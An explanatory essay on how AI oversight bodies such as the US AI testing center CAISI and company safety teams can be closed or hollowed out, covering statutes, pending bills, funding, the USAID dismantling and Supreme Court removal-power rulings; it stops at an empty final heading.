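# Legal protection of AI safety teams and oversight bodies against shutdown

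## How an oversight body or safety team can be closed or emptied

An oversight body is a public office that tests, audits, investigates or regulates others, including parts of its own government. A safety team is a unit inside an AI company that assesses or reduces the risks of the company's own models. Both do work that can delay a product or embarrass a superior, and both usually depend on that superior for their budget, staff and existence. The law gives both some protection against shutdown, but it gives public bodies far more.

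The American government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. Its staff evaluate commercial AI models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. No act of Congress sets out those duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in 2026. Officials created the office and have since renamed it twice. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and NIST's current web page for it is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most writing about the office calls it CAISI.

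Early in 2026, OpenAI disbanded its seven-member mission alignment team and moved the members elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company had set up the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments and attributed them to routine reorganization, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026).

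CAISI exists because of an executive branch decision, and the mission alignment team existed because of a management decision. The same people, or their successors, can reverse either kind of decision. Congress could write CAISI into statute, and a court could then enforce that statute against the Secretary of Commerce. A company team could get similar protection only if the company binds itself or lawmakers step in.

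### Seven routes to closure

There are at least seven ways to stop an oversight body or safety team from working, including outright abolition. A rule that blocks one of them often leaves the others open.

1. Abolish the body. In January 1973 President Nixon's administration announced that the Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal agency that ran grant programs, was to "cease to exist."
2. Merge it into another unit, or rename it. OpenAI folded its safety work back into its research organization in July 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).
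3. Narrow the mandate. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the new list of duties told its staff to focus on "demonstrable risks," in the words of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.
4. Dismiss the leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, Transformer reported.
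5. Withhold the money. In 1973 the head of the Office of Economic Opportunity told grantees to start winding down, although Congress had funded their programs until the end of June.
6. Lay off or reassign the staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across existing teams.
7. Cut off access to information. OpenAI and Anthropic promote the work of outside evaluation firms but can limit what those firms see, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026.

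Routes 3 to 7 can remove the leaders, staff, money, access or duties a body needs to work without legally abolishing it. This is usually called hollowing out, and it is harder to fight than abolition, partly because it is harder to prove. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the Preparedness team, but nobody disputed that senior staff in other teams were now responsible for biological and cyber risks. No public law defines the Preparedness team, so outsiders have little to check the denial against.

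Public bodies can raise the same difficulty. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and the Associated Press said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists a draft guide from the center on evaluating how much AI helps its users, which is open for public comment until February 2027. A court could easily see that the center still exists, but would find it much harder to decide whether it still does the job that people outside government most wanted from it.

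### Statutes, executive orders and internal decisions

A founding statute is the law that creates a body and sets out its powers and duties. The Supreme Court has called federal agencies "creatures of statute" that have only the authority Congress gave them. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) concludes that an agency may therefore restructure itself only as far as a statute allows.

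Whether a statute says "shall" or "may" matters a good deal. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" a center on artificial intelligence within NIST no later than 60 days after enactment, and the center "shall carry out" a list of activities. "Shall" imposes a duty, and courts have ordered agencies to perform duties of that kind, whereas "may" would have left the decision to the Secretary. The bill does not bind anyone yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

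An executive order is a written directive from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated, and that a later President can generally revoke or modify it. An executive order that President Kennedy signed in 1962 sets the procedure for issuing orders, but a President who skips that procedure faces no penalty. An order can quickly change much inside the executive branch, but it cannot change a statute. In September 2026, President Trump ordered departments to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other "non-statutory documents," TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. If Congress had set CAISI's name in statute, the order could not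 have changed that legal name.

Many federal offices rest on a department head's order rather than an executive order. The housekeeping statute, 5 U.S.C. § 301, allows department heads to make rules for the conduct of their department's business, and they have used it, together with their power to delegate, to set up offices that no statute mentions. The Secretary of Labor, for example, created an Administrative Review Board to issue the department's final decisions on whistleblower appeals, and a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement. But a department head can normally rearrange an office created this way. Similarly, a President may abolish an office that a President established but may not reorganize the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress, according to *The President's Reorganization Authority*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that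 is not hostile to presidential power.

The best-known test of that limit came in 1973. Congress had required the Office of Economic Opportunity to run its grant programs through June 1975. President Nixon requested no money for the office in his next budget, and its head began closing it on that basis, although a budget proposal is only a request until Congress acts on it. A federal district court in Washington stopped the closure. The judge held that a duty to carry out a program does not include a power to discontinue it, and that the plan to terminate the office was unlawful without new legislation.

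That ruling is strong, but the Congressional Research Service describes the case law against eliminating a statutory agency as limited. It suggests that the scope of past reorganization powers went untested partly because challengers struggled to show standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that entitles them to sue. An administration may also try to close an agency even when the law is clearly against it. The Hill's *Trump ‘does not have the authority to abolish’ USAID* reported in early 2025 that the research service had concluded the President had no authority to abolish the US Agency for International Development, the foreign aid agency, because Congress had established it. The administration was by then working to transfer some of the agency's authorities to the State Department and elsewhere.

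A statute can also fail to protect a team if it doesn't name the office responsible for the work. Congress often gives a duty to the head of an agency, who can then assign it to any office. A law requiring "the Secretary" to evaluate AI models would keep the evaluations going, at least on paper, without protecting any particular group of evaluators. Congress has to name the office to block route 1, and must also give that office duties by name to make routes 2 and 3 difficult.

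### Permission to exist and money to operate

Congress normally passes two kinds of law for a program. An authorization permits the program to exist and to be funded up to a stated level, and an appropriation lets an agency spend a given sum for a given purpose and period. An authorization provides no funding by itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, but news reports of a bill that "provides" millions often mean only the authorization.

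A draft bill in 2026 would have authorized $100 million for CAISI, and the narrower bill that went through committee would authorize $20 million. Transformer put the center's actual funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from appropriations and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Even if the narrower bill passed, the appropriations committees could still give the center $10 million, or nothing.

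A federal program can continue after its authorization expires, as long as Congress keeps funding it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2025) counts 1,326 authorizations that had expired before the 2025 fiscal year began, and reports that Congress appropriated $500 billion for activities under 457 of them. A program can't continue for long without money, because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

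Appropriations can protect a body as well as defund it. If Congress gives money to a specific office for a specific job, the executive generally may not move that money to a different office without permission. If a President or agency head delays or refuses to spend it, this is impoundment, which is governed by separate laws.

### Who can dismiss whom

Under the Constitution, federal officials who hold significant authority are either principal officers or inferior officers. Principal officers, such as the heads of departments, need the Senate's consent to take office. Inferior officers have limited authority and work under an official below the President. Congress may let the President, a department head or a court appoint them without a Senate vote. Under an old common-law principle, whoever appoints an official may also remove them unless a statute provides otherwise.

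Some statutes give officials for-cause removal protection, which means they can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Officials without it serve at will, so a superior can remove them at any time without giving a reason. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* sharply reduced Congress's power to grant this protection, though the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left the question open for inferior officers. The director of an office without a founding statute has no such protection to enforce, because Congress has written no removal clause for the post.

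In every U.S. state except Montana, private employment is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, with or without a reason. The law forbids dismissal for certain reasons, including race, sex and some kinds of whistleblowing, and a contract can promise more security. But a safety researcher dismissed because the employer no longer wants the work done usually has no legal claim. Most career civil servants have more protection because the government must follow a formal procedure, called a reduction in force, before laying them off.

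Company law does not protect a safety team as a unit. A corporation's board of directors manages the business or supervises the executives who do, and American courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. Setting up, merging and dissolving teams are ordinary management decisions. A safety team is also not a legal person, so it cannot sue or own property, and its members have no right to keep working together.

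### Independence and accountability

One argument for protecting all of these bodies by law is that if the people under scrutiny can close the body that scrutinizes them, its staff have a reason to soften their findings, and everyone else has a reason to discount favorable ones. The threat of closure can have these effects even if no one carries it out. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement worry that someone could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry.

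Others quoted in the same report think closeness to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in Transformer's account, CAISI kept testing models through 2026 with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but had little influence on what the government did with the results. The federal government and the leading AI companies had no legal duty to listen to it, so they may have had no need to interfere with it.

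A deeper objection is that legal protection can weaken accountability. Oversight bodies make mistakes, waste money, grow too friendly with the industry they watch, or continue with tasks that no longer matter. Voters can blame a President or minister for these failures only if that official can do something about them. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that officers who wield executive power must answer to the President, who must therefore be able to remove them. A similar objection applies to companies. In setting out the case for OpenAI's reorganization, TNW observed that a central safety team can become a place where warnings are filed but not acted on. Moving the analysts next to the engineers may improve the work, and a law that froze the organization chart would block useful changes like this as well as harmful ones.

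This objection deserves more weight the more power the body has over others. An office that only tests models and publishes results does limited harm when it errs, because anyone who disagrees can answer in public. But it would be worrying to create an office that could fine companies or stop releases and that nobody could remove.

Few serious proposals try to make a body impossible to close. Congress can repeal any statute it has passed, so even the best-protected agency survives only as long as lawmakers want it to. Most protections instead require someone else to agree to the closure. A closure is unilateral if the person or office that decides on it can carry it out without the approval of the legislature, a court, or a second body inside the company, such as an independent committee of the board. Lutnick's renaming of the AI Safety Institute was unilateral. Nixon tried to close the Office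 of Economic Opportunity unilaterally, but a judge found that the closure needed an act of Congress.

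## Creation by statute and the case of the US AI standards center

A Secretary of Commerce can close CAISI by signing an order. If CAISI had a founding statute, only another act of Congress could legally end it. Members of both parties introduced bills in 2026 that would provide one. The protection these bills would give depends partly on their wording and partly on the existing power of Presidents and Secretaries to reorganize the government.

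### Who can reorganize the government

Starting in 1932, Congress repeatedly passed temporary laws that let the President send it a plan to reorganize executive agencies, which usually took effect unless Congress objected in time. President Nixon used such a plan to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that a chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting against it, which took away the check Congress had relied on. Congress rewrote the law in 1984 so that a plan needed the approval of both chambers and the President's signature, then let the authority lapse at the end of that year. Republicans introduced a bill in 2025 to revive it.

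Even under the last version of the law, a plan could not abolish a cabinet department or end a program that a statute required. Without that law, a President who wants to abolish or merge a statutory office needs an ordinary act of Congress.

The Secretary of Commerce has much more freedom inside the department. A 1950 reorganization plan moved nearly all the functions of the department's officers and bureaus to the Secretary, who may assign them to any officer, bureau or employee. The Secretary can also amend the department orders that set out how each bureau works. The Secretary's power to reassign a task that a later statute gives to a named official is less clear. Commerce's annual spending laws require the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it shifts money in order to reorganize or rename an office, but they do not give the committees a veto.

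A 2020 law added section 22A to the act that governs NIST. The section requires NIST to advance AI standards and support technical guidelines for trustworthy systems. It also required NIST's director to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. These duties belong to NIST as a whole, so if the Secretary closed CAISI and gave its standards work to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, NIST would still comply with section 22A. The section does not require anyone to test commercial models for their usefulness to weapon makers or hackers, which is the work most people have in mind when they want CAISI protected.

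### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office began in 2023. The Commerce Department announced it on November 1 of that year, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* also gives 2023, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives late 2024. By then the AI Safety Institute already had a director, a consortium of more than 200 organizations, and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

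The order told the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating AI. It did not mention an institute, but the department used its general powers to create one to do that work. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The institute survived because its existence did not depend on the order. However, it no longer had the instructions it was set up to carry out, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

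On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced the new name and mission. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties were to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and hostile influence, and to guard against what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The office has therefore survived a change of party, which many people did not expect. But it survived because the new administration found a use for it, and that use has kept changing. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the department removed without explanation a section of its website that described the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its evaluations had little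 apparent effect on the decision. A founding statute would do little to fix that problem unless it also gave the center duties and access that officials could not quietly take back.

### The bills to put the center into law

Representative Obernolte argues that a statute would provide continuity. He told a House hearing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency," according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should codify the center, but said it should concentrate on standards. That is a narrower job than testing models for dangerous abilities, so people who support "codifying CAISI" may disagree about what the center should do.

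Congress has tried before to establish an AI standards center by statute, but the House and Senate bills from 2024 did not become law. The House bill would have authorized $10 million for an AI center at NIST, according to CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate bill cleared committee by voice vote, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

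Four proposals in 2026 dealt with the center. In February, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which uses the center's new name and would place the center in the act that governs NIST. In April, Representatives Ted Lieu and Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which combined the center with safety rules for AI developers and limits on state AI laws. The fourth, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), covers only the center and has advanced furthest. The table uses the version the committee took up, the House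 Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act (draft) | Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the center exist? | Yes, in NIST, within 60 days | Yes, within 60 days; location not fixed | Yes, in NIST, within 90 days | Only if appropriations are available |
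| Mandatory work | Evaluations, a process for voluntary testing agreements, assessments of AI trends | 27 duties, including evaluations and licensing outside auditors | 17 functions, mostly guidance, standards and testing methods | Supporting research on risks, assessing dangerous scenarios; evaluations optional |
| Who leads it? | Director appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Director appointed by the Commerce Secretary | NIST's director; no separate appointment | NIST's director or a designee |
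| Fixed term for the leader | None | None | None | None |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum for the center | $10 million for 2027 |
| Expiry after enactment | 5 years | 3 years | None | 6 years |
| Status in late 2026 | Approved in committee June 25; awaiting a House vote | Split into separate bills | Introduced February 26; not enacted | Introduced April 27; not enacted |

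Three of the texts order an official to establish the center. The American Leadership in AI Act does so "subject to the availability of appropriations," which would give an administration an excuse not to establish it whenever money was short. H.R. 9363 and the Senate bill also place the center inside NIST, so a Secretary could not move it elsewhere without new legislation. The Great American draft only requires the Secretary to establish it, so a later Secretary could argue for putting it almost anywhere in Commerce.

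All four would create a statutory center, but their provisions on the center do not transfer CAISI's current staff or its agreements with developers to it. A Secretary who disliked the existing team could staff the new center with different people and let the old office decline.

#### What the center would have to do

Under the substitute text of H.R. 9363, the director "shall" evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, so a center that stopped testing would clearly be in breach. But the bill sets no minimum number of evaluations. Most of the required evaluations concern "covered" systems, a term the center's director helps define with the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and others. The definition must identify systems with implications for national or economic security, but a later director could still make it narrow.

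According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, the committee slightly widened the center's mandate. It added work on standards for AI agents and research on how models reach their answers, and told the center to track AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

Publication is a weak point. A June 16 text of H.R. 9363 required the director to publish any standards, guidelines and best practices the center developed, but the substitute dropped that requirement six days later. Both versions let the director decide whether to publish evaluations, so under the new law the administration could probably stop CAISI from publishing its assessments again, as it decided to do in June 2026, if the director went along. The Great American draft is somewhat stronger because it would require the center to publish periodic summaries of outside auditors' findings, with redactions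 for trade secrets and security.

That draft also has the center license those auditors, who would check whether frontier developers follow their own safety plans. Without the center, auditors could not get licenses and developers might struggle to arrange the audits the law required, so outsiders would quickly notice if it stopped working. The Senate bill, by contrast, would have the center assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer. Most of the duties it lists concern guidance, such as advising on how to label synthetic content or listing occupations that need AI training. A center that produced only guidance documents could satisfy much of that list.

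Both H.R. 9363 and the Great American draft address the complaint that no one listens to CAISI. They require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would make it harder to exclude the center from formal meetings, but would have less effect on the informal competition to influence the President that, in Transformer's account, decided the export controls.

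#### Leaders, money and expiry

None of the four bills would have prevented the White House from removing Collin Burns after four days. Two let the Secretary choose the center's director, but none gives the center's leader a fixed term or restricts dismissal. The Senate bill does not create the post, although one of its later sections refers to a "Director" of the center.

Obernolte himself called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the center's tasks. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle the number later, Roll Call reported. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. That limit could matter as much as the budget, because the center has to compete with AI companies for staff. The Great American draft would better protect the center by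 letting it charge fees to auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and spend the proceeds without waiting for Congress to appropriate them. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the director would first have to set them by a formal rule.

An expiry clause reverses the main advantage of a founding statute, because the protection disappears if Congress does nothing. If H.R. 9363 became law in December 2026, its section on the center would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The Great American draft would last only until the end of 2029. Only the Senate bill would make the center permanent, though it has the least detail on what the center must be given. A Secretary could keep the office open after the expiry date, but only on the terms it has now. Expiry dates are useful because they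 force Congress to reconsider a body that may have outlived its purpose, and there is a decent case for doing so in a field that changes this fast.

#### Prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9363 left committee on a 29–0 vote. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped to combine it with the other parts of the original draft and bring them to the House floor in December. The part on frontier safety had become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting for a hearing in another committee. In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The article gave the center's funding as $100 million a year, the figure in the original draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch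 Bill* (2026) reported that Trahan had published an outline that would let states keep stricter safety laws, but that no bill text had followed.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3 dies, and its sponsors must start again in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lieu is joining the House Democratic leadership. The center has drawn little opposition from either party, but it is in danger because its supporters keep tying it to larger bills that involve disputes over state law, which have nothing to do with whether NIST should test AI models.

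### How USAID closed while its statute stayed in force

A 2020 act created the Commerce Department's National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that still exists in law but is mostly inactive. FedScoop reported that by February 2026 the committee had not held a public meeting since President Trump returned to office. The closure of the US Agency for International Development is a much larger case, and the hardest recent test of whether a founding statute can protect an agency from shutdown.

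President Kennedy set up USAID by executive order in 1961, and Congress put it into law in 1998. The 1998 act gave President Clinton a short period to abolish the agency through a special reorganization plan, and provided that otherwise USAID would exist within the executive branch. Clinton kept it. The spending law in force in early 2025 also required the administration to consult and notify Congress before using money to eliminate or downsize the agency. On paper, USAID had better protection than any of the AI bills would give CAISI.

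The administration took the agency apart in about ten weeks:

- On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid, and the State Department soon told contractors and grantees to stop work.
- Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, gained access to USAID's computer systems. The agency's headquarters closed on February 3, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was now its acting head.
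- Later in February the administration put most of USAID's direct employees on leave and began layoffs.
- On March 10 Rubio said the government had canceled 83% of the agency's programs and that the State Department would run the rest.
- On March 28 the State Department notified Congress that it would absorb the functions it wanted by July 1 and discontinue the others. USAID told its staff that it would eliminate nearly every position that no statute required.

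None of these steps formally abolished USAID. Together they left an agency with a legal existence and almost nothing else.

The courts were divided, and slow by comparison. A judge in Washington blocked the plan to put employees on leave, then lifted the order two weeks later because the employees probably had to take their complaints to federal labor boards first. On March 18 Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland ruled that Musk and DOGE had likely violated the Constitution, in part because only Congress has the power to close an agency it created. He treated the dismantling as an attempt to abolish the agency, even though it still existed in name. For anyone who wants to challenge the hollowing out of an agency, this is the most useful principle stated in the affair.

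The ruling had little practical effect. It came 43 days after the headquarters closed, and it restrained Musk and DOGE rather than Rubio. Ten days later an appeals court suspended it, finding that USAID's own officials had probably made or approved the challenged decisions. One of the three appeals judges, Roger Gregory, agreed to the suspension but wrote that the executive branch had likely acted unconstitutionally and that the workers had sued the wrong defendants. Other lawsuits, over the unspent aid money, depended on the law of impoundment.

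On July 1, 2025, USAID stopped running foreign aid, the job Congress had created it to do. The 1998 provision was still in force, but the State Department had taken over roughly 1,000 programs, and an agency that had employed more than 10,000 people kept only a small staff to close the accounts.

A founding statute can protect an agency from a determined President if a court enforces it in time. The 1973 ruling that saved the Office of Economic Opportunity rested on much the same principle as Judge Chuang's, and it worked because the judge ruled before the office had been dismantled. But a statute that lets only Congress close an agency is a weak defense when the leaders of Congress are content to see it closed. The majority in Congress declined to defend USAID, and in July 2025 it canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid at the President's request.

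The wording of USAID's statutes also weakened its protection. The 1998 act provided for the agency's existence, but the main foreign aid law gives most of its powers to the President, who had delegated them to the Secretary of State, who had delegated them to USAID. Rubio could therefore take many of them back without affecting the agency's founding provision. H.R. 9363 avoids this weakness by explicitly assigning the evaluations to the center's director. If the Secretary of Commerce gave that work to another office and left the director with nothing to do, a court could find that this violated the text.

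In the USAID layoffs, the administration treated the positions required by statute as the minimum and cut almost everything above it, which suggests how little an administration might leave in place while claiming to obey the law. H.R. 9363 requires the Secretary to fill only one position at the center, the director's, and merely allows other hiring. Congress could raise that minimum fairly easily, for instance by requiring a set number of evaluations each year and a report to Congress on each one. A missed report would be apparent within months, and a judge could count the evaluations without having to decide how many staff an AI testing center needs.

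## Limits on firing the people in charge

H.R. 9363 would require the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a director for the AI standards center, but the Secretary could dismiss that director at any time. For most of the past century, Congress's standard protection against such dismissals, at least in agencies led by a board, was to let the President remove board members only for cause. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) took that option away for most agencies with power over the public. Congress still has some substitutes, but two of them failed in 2025.

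### How for-cause protection worked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was the leading example. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," which did not include disagreement over policy. A new President therefore inherited most of the commissioners and could not replace them early without one of those reasons. The President could still influence the commission's budget and, in recent decades, choose the chair.

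Apart from impeachment, the Constitution does not say how an executive official may lose office, so the courts had to decide whether Congress could restrict removal by law. *Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom President Wilson had fired without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice Taft, a former President, held that the law was invalid because Presidents must be able to remove officials for whom they can no longer take responsibility. Because the law required Senate consent but did not limit the President's reasons for firing someone, *Myers* did not strictly settle whether Congress could impose such limits.

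In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary and won unanimously. The Court reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because its work was "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of statutes) and "quasi-judicial" (deciding cases). It also reasoned that officials are unlikely to stay independent of someone who can fire them at will. European Union law still applies that reasoning to data protection authorities.

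Congress then created dozens of agencies on this pattern. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court extended the protection to an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and was an inferior officer. It upheld the limit on dismissal by seven votes to one because the limit did not stop the President from doing the job the Constitution assigns. But the Court also remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as at least partly executive, which undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*.

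From 2010 the Court became much less willing to accept limits on the President's power to fire officials. In *Free Enterprise Fund* it rejected a double layer of protection, in which the President could remove one set of officials only for cause and those officials could remove a second set only for cause. In *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected protection for an agency's sole director, in that case the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency a year later. By then the Court recognized only two exceptions to the President's removal power, one for expert boards without substantial executive power and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

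In 2025 President Trump stopped observing the removal clauses. According to the Congressional Research Service, he dismissed dozens of officials they covered, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The President did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, and told them only that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The lower courts sided with Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* bound them. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, and on June 29, 2026, it ruled for the President by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court reasons roughly as follows:

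1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who must ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Its authors had considered an executive council and rejected it.
2. One person cannot execute every law, so officers do it on the President's behalf. They use the President's power and have none of their own.
3. The President can answer for those officers only by being able to remove them. Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments. The House deleted words that seemed to grant the President a power of removal, because its members had concluded that the President already had one.
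4. *Humphrey's Executor* avoided this rule only by declaring that the FTC had no executive power. That was wrong even in 1935, and Slaughter did not try to defend it.
5. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. These are executive powers, so the President may remove the commissioners at will.

The argument behind these steps is that voters know whom to blame for a bad decision, and whom to vote out, if one person is responsible for the whole executive branch. If a protected board makes the decision, the President can disown it and the board's members never face an election. Alexander Hamilton made much the same complaint about executive councils in 1788, arguing that they conceal faults and destroy responsibility.

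Roberts added that an agency protected from the President still faces political pressure, since it tends to become more responsive to Congress. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, in support. He also warned that if Congress may shield the FTC because independence seems reasonable, it could shield the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department too, and a newly elected President might be unable to carry out the program people had voted for. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that the officials described as independent experts often were not. Humphrey, for example, was a former congressman with close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated.

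In her dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, Justice Sotomayor first disputes the history. The Constitution lets Congress create offices and does not mention a presidential power to remove the people in them. The 1789 debate was about whether the Senate had to consent to a removal, and did not settle whether Congress could limit the reasons for one. Since 1887, Congress has repeatedly passed for-cause clauses, and Presidents of both parties have signed them.

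In her dissent, Sotomayor also denies that commissioners were unaccountable. The FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next because Presidents chose its chair and influenced its budget. She accepts that accountability matters but argues that continuity and impartial administration matter too, and that Congress and the President are better placed than judges to balance them. She warns that officials who fear dismissal will try to please the President, and that a limit on the number of commissioners from one party means little once the President can fire everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

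The accountability argument is very strong for agencies that give orders to the public, and the dissent doesn't fully answer it. The argument is weaker for a body that examines the government itself, because voters can punish a President only for failures they hear about, and a President who can dismiss the examiners has some control over what voters hear.

### Why Federal Reserve governors kept their protection

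On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) by five votes to four, refusing to let President Trump's dismissal of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, take effect while her lawsuit continued. In August 2025 a housing official had accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and then sent her a letter of dismissal, the first attempt to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

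Roberts, again writing for the majority, relied on the history of central banking. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and most or all of their directors answered to private shareholders. Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin such a bank's credit. The majority considered the Federal Reserve the successor to these banks and concluded that its governors could have similar independence.

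The dissenters in *Slaughter* voted with Roberts in this case, but Sotomayor had asked there why the same reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. Her question is fair. The majority's answer depends almost entirely on tradition, and an AI agency has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Congress probably could not get around this by putting an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve, because the Supreme Court said it was not approving new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

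*Cook* also explains what for-cause protection requires where it survives. The law on the Federal Reserve gives governors a fixed term and allows removal "for cause," but it doesn't describe a procedure. The Court held that this wording entitles a governor to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. The social media post did not meet that standard. The Court did not fully define "cause," but it said the misconduct must be serious enough to suggest unfitness for the office and must not be an excuse to install someone more agreeable. Because Cook had no chance to respond, the dismissal was probably void from the start. President Trump may try again with the proper procedure.

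According to a footnote in *Cook*, a fixed term without a removal clause limits only how long an official may serve, so the President may fire an official in the first week of a five-year term. Adding a five-year term to H.R. 9363 would therefore not have protected Collin Burns from being fired.

### An AI commission and a CAISI director after *Slaughter*

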